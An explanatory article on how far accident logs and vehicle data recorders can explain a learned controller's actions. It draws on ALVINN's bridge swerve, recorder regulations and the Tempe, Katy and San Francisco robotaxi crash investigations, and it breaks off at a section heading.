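# What logs can and cannot explain about a learned controller's decision after an accident

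## What would it mean to explain a learned controller's action?

A learned controller, which engineers also call a policy, turns sensor readings into actions using a rule fitted to data or rewards during training rather than written by a programmer. Such controllers steer cars and move robot arms. When one injures somebody, investigators usually begin with the log, a time-stamped record of what the sensors received, how the system labeled its surroundings and its own state, and what commands it sent to brakes, wheels or motors. How much of the action the log can explain depends on what counts as an explanation. This problem is older than the self-driving industry, and one early case is simple enough to trace in full.

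### The swerve at the bridge

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a Humvee to drive itself. He would steer for a few minutes while a neural network trained on the camera images and his steering, then let the network take over. On one run, according to Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

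The system was ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, and it was tiny by present standards. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes its layout. Software shrank each camera frame to 30 by 32 pixels. Those 960 values fed four intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The vehicle steered towards the centre of the most active cluster of outputs. Every input was connected to every intermediate unit, and every intermediate unit to every output, for a total of 3,960 connections. Each connection had a weight, a number that set how strongly one unit raised or lowered the next one's value. Training compared the network's steering on each frame with the human driver's and adjusted the weights slightly to narrow the gap.

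Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It places the swerve on a four-lane divided highway, whereas the magazine places it on city streets. The network had trained on about two miles of that road, with grass always visible along the left edge of the picture. In the shrunken image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle was a good guide to steering because it grew larger as the vehicle drifted left and needed to turn further right. Training therefore put large weights on the pixels in the upper corners and small ones on those in the centre and bottom. On the bridge, a concrete barrier stood where the grass had been.

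Pomerleau had several kinds of evidence for this diagnosis. He ran the network on 180 test images, 32 of which contained a guardrail, and found that its average steering error more than doubled on those 32. He drew the weights as a picture, with light squares for positive and dark squares for negative, which showed that the network relied heavily on the corners of the image. He then retrained the network with software that, on three presentations out of four, added a patch of uniform brightness to the image or recoloured an existing one, mostly near the upper corners. The retrained network had small weights in the corners and relied mainly on the painted line at the left of the lane. It crossed the bridge where the earlier network had failed and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering. An earlier remedy, adding random speckle to the whole image, had made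 the steering worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the only clear feature.

The retraining is the best evidence here, because it changed the suspected cause and the swerve went away. It does not fully isolate the grass, however, because the added patches would have weakened the network's reliance on anything in the corners, including passing cars, and the original network had also swerved slightly towards or away from cars depending on their brightness.

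If the Humvee had crashed and investigators had recovered only its camera frames and steering angles, they could have seen the road, the bridge and the barrier, and timed the swerve to a fraction of a second. But the same record would fit a network that steered by the grass and lost it, a network that turned away from any large bright shape, or a network that treated the barrier's edge as a lane line. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would have needed to examine the network's 3,960 weights and the two miles of roadside that the vehicle had passed before the run began.

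### What the controller computes and what the log keeps

A network's activations are the values its units take on while it processes an input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines them layer by layer, starting with the input *x* as layer zero, so *a*₀ = *x*. Each later layer is a function of the one before it, *a*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*a*ₖ₋₁), and the weights, θ, determine those functions. The last layer is the output *y*, so the whole controller is *y* = *f*(*x*; θ). The activations change with every frame, but the weights change only when somebody retrains the network.

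A log contains *x* and some version of *y*, usually an actuator command, which is an instruction to a part that moves the machine, such as a brake or a gripper. ALVINN's network instead output a directive such as "drive along an arc of 30 metres' radius", which conventional control software turned into motor signals. Many logs also contain state labels, which are named internal outputs such as "bicycle" or "automation engaged". ALVINN had no labels for its surroundings, not even for grass, which it relied on heavily.

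Whether useful labels exist depends on how engineers have built the controller. In a modular system, separate stages pass readable outputs to one another. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the standard sequence for a car, in which a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control layer converts that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. If the car hits a cyclist, investigators can check each module's output in turn. They may find that the perception module identified the bicycle correctly but the prediction module forecast the wrong path for it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the design's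 main advantage. But if the perception module is itself a trained network, a wrong label shows where the fault arose without showing why the network produced it.

In an end-to-end system, one network maps sensor inputs to actions or to a planned path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies the lack of interpretability as a particular difficulty of such systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to ALVINN and warns that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. Many recent systems described this way still detect objects, track them and forecast their movements internally. They count as end-to-end because all of those parts are trained together to improve the final plan. The term now also covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

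An end-to-end car may well produce a log full of labels, but it is hard to know whether the plan depended on them. In a strict pipeline, the planner receives only what the earlier modules pass to it. Guan and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since information present in the sensor stream can be lost along the way. But it helps an investigator, because a recorder placed between the modules and the planner can capture everything the planner acted on. A network trained as a whole, however, may output "pedestrian" and compute its path from other features without using that label.

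### Three questions behind one "why"

"Why did it do that?" can ask for at least three different things:

- The sequence of events: what happened, in what order, on the way to the harm?
- The mechanism: what in the input, and in the computation inside the network, produced the action?
- The training history: why did training produce a controller that computes in this way?

For the Humvee, the sequence of events is that the vehicle reached the bridge, the steering swung to one side, and the driver took the wheel. The mechanism is that bright pixels arrived where the network had large weights suited to dark ones, and pushed the intermediate units towards the wrong outputs. The training history is two miles of driving with unbroken grass. More driving might not have helped, which nobody would guess from the mechanism. Pomerleau reasoned that bridges are so rare that a network could lower its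 total error by continuing to steer by the grass, despite a large mistake on the few frames without it.

With hand-written software, the code itself largely answers the question of mechanism, and the programmer can say why it was written that way. With a learned controller, people specify how the network learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, and uses the word interpretability for the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Even for a network as small as ALVINN, reading the weights was not enough. In a network that Pomerleau trained on roads of varying width, one of the intermediate units had strong connections to the far right column of pixels, and he could only call these connections puzzling.

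Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *ExPLAIND* that existing methods tend to trace a network's behaviour to its components, its training data or the course of its training, one at a time. Their method combines all three by writing a trained network's output as the output of the untrained network plus a sum of small contributions, one for each combination of training example, training step and weight. Storing every contribution would take memory proportional to the product of the numbers of examples, steps, weights and outputs, so in practice they add up large groups of contributions. The method also needs the training examples and snapshots of the weights taken during training, which an accident log does not contain.

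### The but-for test

Answering each of these questions means identifying causes, and lawyers and philosophers share a simple test for a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American law is whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's act. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on the same idea, that a cause is "something that makes a difference". In his theory, as the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. The test gives the wrong answer when two factors were each enough on their own, but it works well in most cases.

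For a controller, the question becomes whether the action would have differed had this factor differed. To test a feature of the scene, investigators replace *x* with an altered input *x*′ and compare *f*(*x*′; θ) with *f*(*x*; θ). For the Humvee, *x* is the frame with the barrier and *x*′ is the same frame with grass painted over the barrier. If the network swerves on the first and holds its lane on the second, replacing the barrier with grass changed the action. To test a step in the computation, investigators overwrite one activation and let the later layers run. To test the training history, they change the training data, train again to get new weights θ′, and present the same frame, which is close to what Pomerleau did. Changing one thing and observing whether the action changes is a counterfactual test. It differs from plain replay, in which investigators run the same controller again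 on the unaltered recorded inputs.

Watching the controller drive, for however long, cannot in general replace such a test. On ALVINN's training road, the grass and the painted line shift together in the image as the vehicle drifts, so a network that steers by the grass would turn the wheel in the same way and at the same moments as one that steers by the line. A log of a thousand trips along those two miles would fit both networks equally well, and their steering would differ only where the grass stops.

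Joshi and colleagues place this on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. The lowest rung asks whether two things occur together, the middle rung asks what happens when somebody changes one of them, and the top rung asks what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The but-for question about an accident is on the top rung, but a log provides evidence only on the lowest because it records what did happen. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues about structural causal models, which are sets of equations that state how each variable gets its value from others. The proof shows that for almost all such models, observational data do not determine the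 answers to questions on the two higher rungs.

Observation can still be useful despite that result, because roads sometimes vary in the feature that matters. The 32 guardrail images, for example, gave Pomerleau a contrast that he had not arranged. But a guardrail seldom appears while everything else stays the same, so investigators cannot count on finding the one comparison they need.

The missing information has to come from an intervention on the controller or from a model of it. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, demonstrate this with a simulated crash. They turn the log into a list of equations, such as the other car's position being 1.376 and its turn signal being "right". To ask a but-for question, they change one of these entries, for example setting the position to 1.250, and a logic solver uses the controller's program to work out what the controller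 would have done.

The same holds for the sequence of events, where the model describes the physical world and the people in it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) analyses a crash in which a car operated by Uber struck a pedestrian. Sensors and logs establish what happened, and a causal model describes what would have happened under other actions. In that model, the crash does not occur if Uber changes the car's path but still occurs if the human driver tries to prevent it, so Uber counts as a cause and the driver does not. The conclusion about the driver follows from an equation that the modellers wrote, and rereading the log could not show whether that equation is correct.

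A log records the sequence of events directly, in as much detail as the recorder's design and the applicable standards provide. It also records the parts of the mechanism that are the input, the action and, in a modular system, some of the stages between them. Without the weights, though, nobody can compute what the controller would have done on an altered frame. The log contains nothing about the training history. Pomerleau could answer all three questions because he had the vehicle, the weights and the training road. An investigator who arrives after a crash has the log and must obtain the rest from whoever trained the controller.

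## What do recorders store?

A log's contents depend on which recorder the machine carried. A car may have a small crash recorder tied to its airbags, a second one that records when automation was driving and, if it belongs to a robotaxi company, a far larger engineering log. Replaying the network's decision requires the most data: the sensor data as the network received it, the exact software and weights in use that day, and anything the network had carried over from earlier frames. Regulators mostly wrote their rules for other purposes, and the recorders they require store much less than replay requires.

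### The crash recorder in ordinary cars

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder. The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require carmakers to fit recorders, but it standardises the data recorded by those that are fitted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, says in *Event Data Recorders* (2026) that they are meant to help investigators understand how the vehicle was moving just before a serious crash.

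For the seconds before a crash, the recorder must store speed, throttle position and whether the brake was on. For the crash itself, it must store the change in velocity every hundredth of a second, the driver's seat belt status and the timing of the airbags. Steering angle is optional. The recorder holds the latest readings in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory when velocity changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires.

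The original 2006 rule required five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second, or about ten readings per field. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings. At 50 km/h, a car travels seven metres between readings under the old rule and 1.4 metres under the new one. NHTSA's research had found that five seconds often missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and crashes where a car left the road.

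Few cars have to meet the new standard yet. Carmakers objected that they would need more permanent memory, and larger capacitors to finish writing the data if a crash cut the power. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little extra memory. In May 2026, NHTSA gave carmakers more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. A car built in December 2026 may still keep only five seconds.

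Even the longer record has two serious gaps when a learned controller is involved. The trigger can miss the accidents that matter most, because hitting a pedestrian or cyclist barely slows a car. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of advice that the British transport research company TRL gave the UK government, Chen and Hynd (2025) warn that such collisions may not be recorded. The US rule also has no field for whether a person or an automated system was driving. The equivalent UN rule, Regulation 160, excludes the date, time and place of the event (EUR-Lex), so investigators may struggle to match the crash data with any other log. A UN working group is drafting fields for driver-assistance systems, a stage of its work scheduled for March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the documents behind vehicle regulations.

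### Recording who was in control

A separate device, the data storage system for automated driving, covers the second gap. In its simplest form, it keeps a list of time-stamped events. UN Regulation 157, which governs systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, has required one since it took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

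Under Regulation 157, the recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry marks a single moment, so there is no sampling rate or time window. An entry contains the type of event, the date and the time to within a second and, where appropriate, a reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

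These reasons explain changes of mode. An entry might show that the system asked the driver to take over because the driver had unbuckled the seat belt, or that it switched off because the driver turned the wheel. Nothing in the list would explain why the system steered left while it was in control. Chen and Hynd say such a record can confirm that the automated system was driving at the time of an incident, which in Great Britain would make the company behind it liable rather than the person on board. The main aim of the record, however, was to monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control, according to a UN meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

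The UN's newer regulation goes further and covers automated driving systems in general. UN News (2026) lists a data storage system among its requirements. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the regulation on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, serves countries that belong to a different UN vehicle agreement.

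The new design again uses time-stamped entries to mark events such as activation, deactivation and the system's response when it can no longer continue safely. They also mark exits from the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. A trigger such as a collision also starts a time series of readings that covers the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group agreed in spring 2026 to make visual images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that the group had already approved definitions for "detected objects", which suggests that recorders may store some of what the perception software reported.

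With fourteen seconds of images, investigators could see the scene and compare it with the list of detected objects. If a cyclist is clearly visible in the images but missing from the list, the fault probably arose in perception. To replay the network's computation, investigators would need the same frames that the network received, at the same resolution and rate. Many cars also feed their networks data from radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the replay would need those data too. Chen and Hynd describe the time series as a way to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" Both questions concern the sequence of events, not the computation that produced the response.

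China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, is already in force. According to translated extracts of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), it has applied since 1 January 2026 to new models seeking approval. It divides recorders into two types:

- A Type I recorder stores data around particular events. Besides collisions, these include "events with collision risk", which the standard defines as moments when the automated system requests braking harder than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity.
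- A Type II recorder stores data throughout the time that the automated system is active. Buses and heavier trucks must have this type, while cars and light vans may have either.

The braking trigger is useful because it captures near misses as well as crashes, but it works only when the controller commands hard braking. A controller that failed to detect a pedestrian would not command hard braking, so the trigger would not activate in the case that investigators most want to understand. A sudden swerve, like that of Pomerleau's Humvee at the bridge, would not set it off either. Continuous recording avoids this problem because someone can decide afterwards which minutes mattered.

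Officials know that these rules fit the newest controllers poorly. In October 2026, Japan presented a paper on end-to-end systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such systems reach decisions, that results are hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators will struggle to find root causes. Japan proposed first identifying the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. Any new recording duty is therefore some way off. The United States has no federal equivalent of the UN recorder. Its regulator is revising voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on data capture, and will take comments until July 2027.

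### What robotaxi companies keep

Engineers who develop automated cars need far more data than these rules require, because they use recorded drives to find errors, test new software and train new networks. Standards bodies have tried to describe a useful minimum. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* recommends 39 data elements to establish what the driving system "saw" and "did". These records matter because, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out, the system could be the only witness to a collision in a car without a driver. For trials in the United Kingdom, BSI's *Data collection and management for automated vehicle trials* specifies how organisations should collect, store and share data for incident investigations. Companies don't have to follow these documents unless a regulator or a contract requires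 it.

California has gone furthest towards requiring raw input. Its Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle on general sale or in public service to have a separate mechanism that stores, in read-only form, the autonomous technology's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The manufacturer must keep the data for three years. Any collision while the vehicle is driving itself triggers storage, including one that injures a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. The law does not require the manufacturer to preserve the network's weights with the data.

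A company's own development log typically runs for as long as the car drives. It includes camera frames, lidar and radar returns, the objects the software detected, the paths it predicted and planned, and the commands it sent. No general rule sets the fields or sampling rates, and companies seldom publish them in full. Waymo's Open Dataset, a sample of drives that the robotaxi company released to researchers in 2019, gives some idea of the scale. It consists mostly of 20-second stretches of data from five cameras and five lidars, recorded ten times a second. The new US crash recorder covers the same duration at the same rate, but it stores values such as speed rather than images. A single front-camera frame in the dataset is 1920 by 1280 pixels, or about 7.4 megabytes before compression, so 20 seconds from that camera take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

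Because recordings take up so much storage, a company may compress the images, drop some frames or delete uneventful drives. Even compression that a person would not notice changes the numbers that enter the network, so replaying the compressed frames may not reproduce the original action exactly.

The log does not need to contain the weights. A whole fleet usually shares one set, so a version number is enough if the company has kept the matching file. Activations are too numerous to store routinely for every frame, but anyone with the exact input, weights and software can recompute them, provided that the computation gives the same result each time.

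### A field for the reason

A robot in a shop or a care home usually has neither an airbag to trigger a recorder nor a rule that requires one like a car's. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and relevant internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to discover "why and how" a robot had caused an accident. Five years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. It has three types of record:

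- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records contain the operational data. When the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The data can include sound clips, camera frames, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, and readings from touch, infrared and motion sensors. Each motor has separate fields for the position the controller demanded and the position the motor reached, so an investigator could tell a bad command from a jammed joint. The suggested recording intervals are two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and ten seconds for camera frames, with extra records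 whenever a user gives a command. These intervals may suit a slow wheeled robot, but an arm can strike somebody and draw back in the two seconds between records.

Unlike the car recorders, this draft has a field for the robot's decision, separate from the inputs and the movements. The field contains a four-digit code for the robot's next action, such as turning left or stopping, followed by a short text giving the reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors, two of which show raised readings. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected", with a comment that the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right.

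That text can be excellent evidence on a robot with hand-written rules. The line of code that orders the turn can also write the reason, so the record shows the condition that triggered the turn. A neural network that converts sensor readings straight into wheel speeds has no such line. Its makers could leave the reason blank, which the draft permits, or add another program to write reasons, but then nothing guarantees that the text matches the network's computation. Winfield and colleagues leave the meaning of the codes to the manufacturer or operator. The decision field is optional, as are all the sensor and motor fields, so a robot could meet the draft standard while recording little besides the time.

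The standard has no field for the version of the controller's software or weights, although manufacturers may define extra fields. Nobody is required to follow it. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield described this first version as incomplete and invited comments. The project had already tested model recorders on two small research robots.

### Logging duties in the AI Act and in aviation

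The European Union's AI Act requires logging for many kinds of machine, but it is much less specific. Article 12 requires that "high-risk" AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, or monitoring its operation. The article lists no fields, except for certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces, and sets no sampling rate or time window. Separate articles require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A supplier might satisfy Article 12 with a list of warnings and mode changes, and the text does not mention weights or activations.

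The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to begin in August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Cars and aircraft will remain largely outside it even then. Separate laws govern them, and the Act requires the European Commission only to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

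The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer to asking for an explanation. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, the agency asks applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. It also asks for a record from monitors that check whether the inputs stayed within the conditions the component was designed for. Such a monitor on Pomerleau's Humvee might have marked the bridge as unlike the training road. That would have given investigators a reason to look at the training data, although it would not have identified the missing grass.

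The agency thus starts from the explanation investigators will need and leaves the applicant to work out which data would provide it. One aircraft might record raw inputs and another a few status values. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and the agency published a proposal for more formal specifications in November 2025.

### The recorders compared

The table lists what each rule requires and what each practice usually includes. A car may carry several of these recorders, and a manufacturer may store more data than the rules require.

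| Recorder | Raw sensor input | State labels | Software and weights version | Internal activations | Enough for a replay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash recorder (Part 563) | No | None for automated driving | Not required | No | No; shows how the car moved |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Changes of mode, with reasons | Software version; weights not stored | No | No; shows what was in control |
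| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) and China's GB 44497-2024 | Selected images at most | Changes of mode; some data on surroundings | Version number at most | No | No; shows control, movement and part of the scene |
| California's collision record | Yes, for at least 30 seconds | Not required | Not required | No | Only if the company has kept the weights and software |
| Robotaxi development log | Usually, sometimes compressed | Usually many | Usually a version number; weights stored elsewhere | Rarely | Often, with the company's help |
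| Draft ethical black box | Optional readings and still frames | Optional decision code and reason | No dedicated field | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 (not yet applicable) | Not specified | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not specified | Not specified | Not assured |
| European aviation guidance | Where needed to explain behaviour | Results of monitoring | Not specified here | Not specified | Depends on the applicant's design |

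## What have logs settled in real crashes?

Investigators have now used these recorders in enough crashes to show that it is usually easy to establish whether the driver or the software was controlling the car. It is harder to work out why the software braked late or not at all, especially when the company that holds the data will not release it.

### Katy, Texas: who controlled the speed?

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in the front room. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

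Three days later, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave a different account on social media. He wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and kept the pedal down even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, also had data recovered from the car. According to its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned the software on and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

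Investigators could answer the main question from a single reading, an accelerator pedal position of 100%, without knowing anything about the neural network. Driving software can speed a car up without moving the pedal, so the reading means that something was pressing on it. The software's state label matched what the driver had told police and, taken alone, would have pointed to the software.

The reading did not show why the driver pressed the pedal. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". An unconscious driver, an impatient one and one who mistook the accelerator for the brake could all produce the same reading. The searches are some evidence of impatience, but they do not show what he meant to do that evening.

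NTSB's preliminary report also does not establish whether the software was still steering. The street ends at a junction where traffic has to turn right, but the car went straight on. NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it published the report, so The Next Web's summary overstates the report by saying NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, was the cause.

### Tempe, Arizona: a pedestrian under changing labels

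On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise, but the automated system was driving. *Designing Accountable Systems* presents a causal model of this crash.

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a modular system that detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras. Uber gave investigators the recorded labels, predicted paths and planned actions, along with a playback of the sensor data. The investigators used these to build the timeline in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table gives a shortened version.

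| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane | None |
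| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Wait ends; alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
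| 0.02 | 39 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel |

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software mislabeled her throughout, but a car can avoid an object without identifying it correctly. The fatal error was in how the software used those labels to predict her path.

According to the NTSB, the software assigned each object a goal based on its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also used each object's tracking history (its earlier positions), but discarded that history whenever the label changed.

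Each time the label changed, therefore, the software treated the woman walking across the road as an object with no past movement, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record some of her movement, it combined that history with the goal associated with the label and predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The radar had estimated her speed when it first detected her, but when the lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine.

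With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally placed her fully in the car's path and classified the situation as an emergency. It then held back its planned braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had programmed this delay for cases where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

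Removing the wait might not have been enough. The software was designed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. At the permitted rate, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the emergency began. After the wait, the software therefore planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert.

A log of outputs does not contain the rules that produced them. Someone who had only the timeline might notice that the predicted path kept returning to "static" when the label changed, and guess that the software was discarding earlier positions. But they could not confirm from the timeline that this was a fixed rule, or learn the reason for the one-second wait. Investigators needed the system's design and an explanation from Uber, whose self-driving unit's chief of staff was in the investigation's vehicle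 automation group. Uber later changed both rules and reported that newer software, given the recorded sensor data, would have braked much earlier.

The recorded plans also show why the car was slowing slightly 1.5 seconds before impact, just as the woman reached its lane. The software had planned the slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact, because the car was due to turn right at the next junction. On a speed trace alone, the slowdown would look like a late reaction to her.

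The explanation does not adequately account for the labels themselves. In describing the recorded data, NTSB attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking. These reasons explain the path prediction better than the label. By NTSB's own description, the software could predict that someone it continually classified as a pedestrian would cross between junctions, so the pedestrian label must have been available away from crosswalks.

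The lack of a crosswalk also does not explain why the label kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other. NTSB's timeline gives the time of each change but not the feature of the sensor data that produced it. The handover from radar to lidar might explain the first change but not the later ones, which all came from lidar. A person walking beside a bicycle may resemble several categories, but that is a guess, and the timeline does not include the data needed to test it.

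### San Francisco: a correct forecast and a lost pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, a law firm's report and a technical analysis of root causes. The technical report is heavily redacted. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

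The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were accelerating side by side towards a crosswalk on the far side of a junction. The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk, against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. During the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned prediction module forecast that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived.

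The forecast was right in a narrow sense, because she left the lane 5.3 seconds before the impact. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up gave the car less time to deal with anything unexpected.

Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second later the Cruise software lost track of her, and from then on recognised her only intermittently.

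She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. According to the technical report, immediate braking would have prevented the collision. The car instead sped up slightly. It sent steering and braking commands only 0.25 seconds before impact, after its software detected an unidentified object in the road ahead. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

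The car's front bumper had struck the pedestrian, but the software recorded a side impact. The software diagnosed collisions from the objects it had tracked just beforehand, and the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar. The car stopped, then began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reduce the risk of another crash by bringing the car to a stable stop. A mapping error also helped trigger it.

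The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It ended the manoeuvre early because a wheel was slipping, not because it had identified a person. If it had not ended the manoeuvre early, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

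The record thus traces the dragging to a wrong label and a programmed manoeuvre. It explains the lost tracking much less fully. Cruise staff considered it unrealistic to track a pedestrian through such an impact, which may be a fair engineering judgement but does not identify what made the software lose her at that moment. Koopman could also establish that the learned module predicted she would clear the lane, but not which features of her position or movement led to that prediction.

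### Readable stages between sensor and brake

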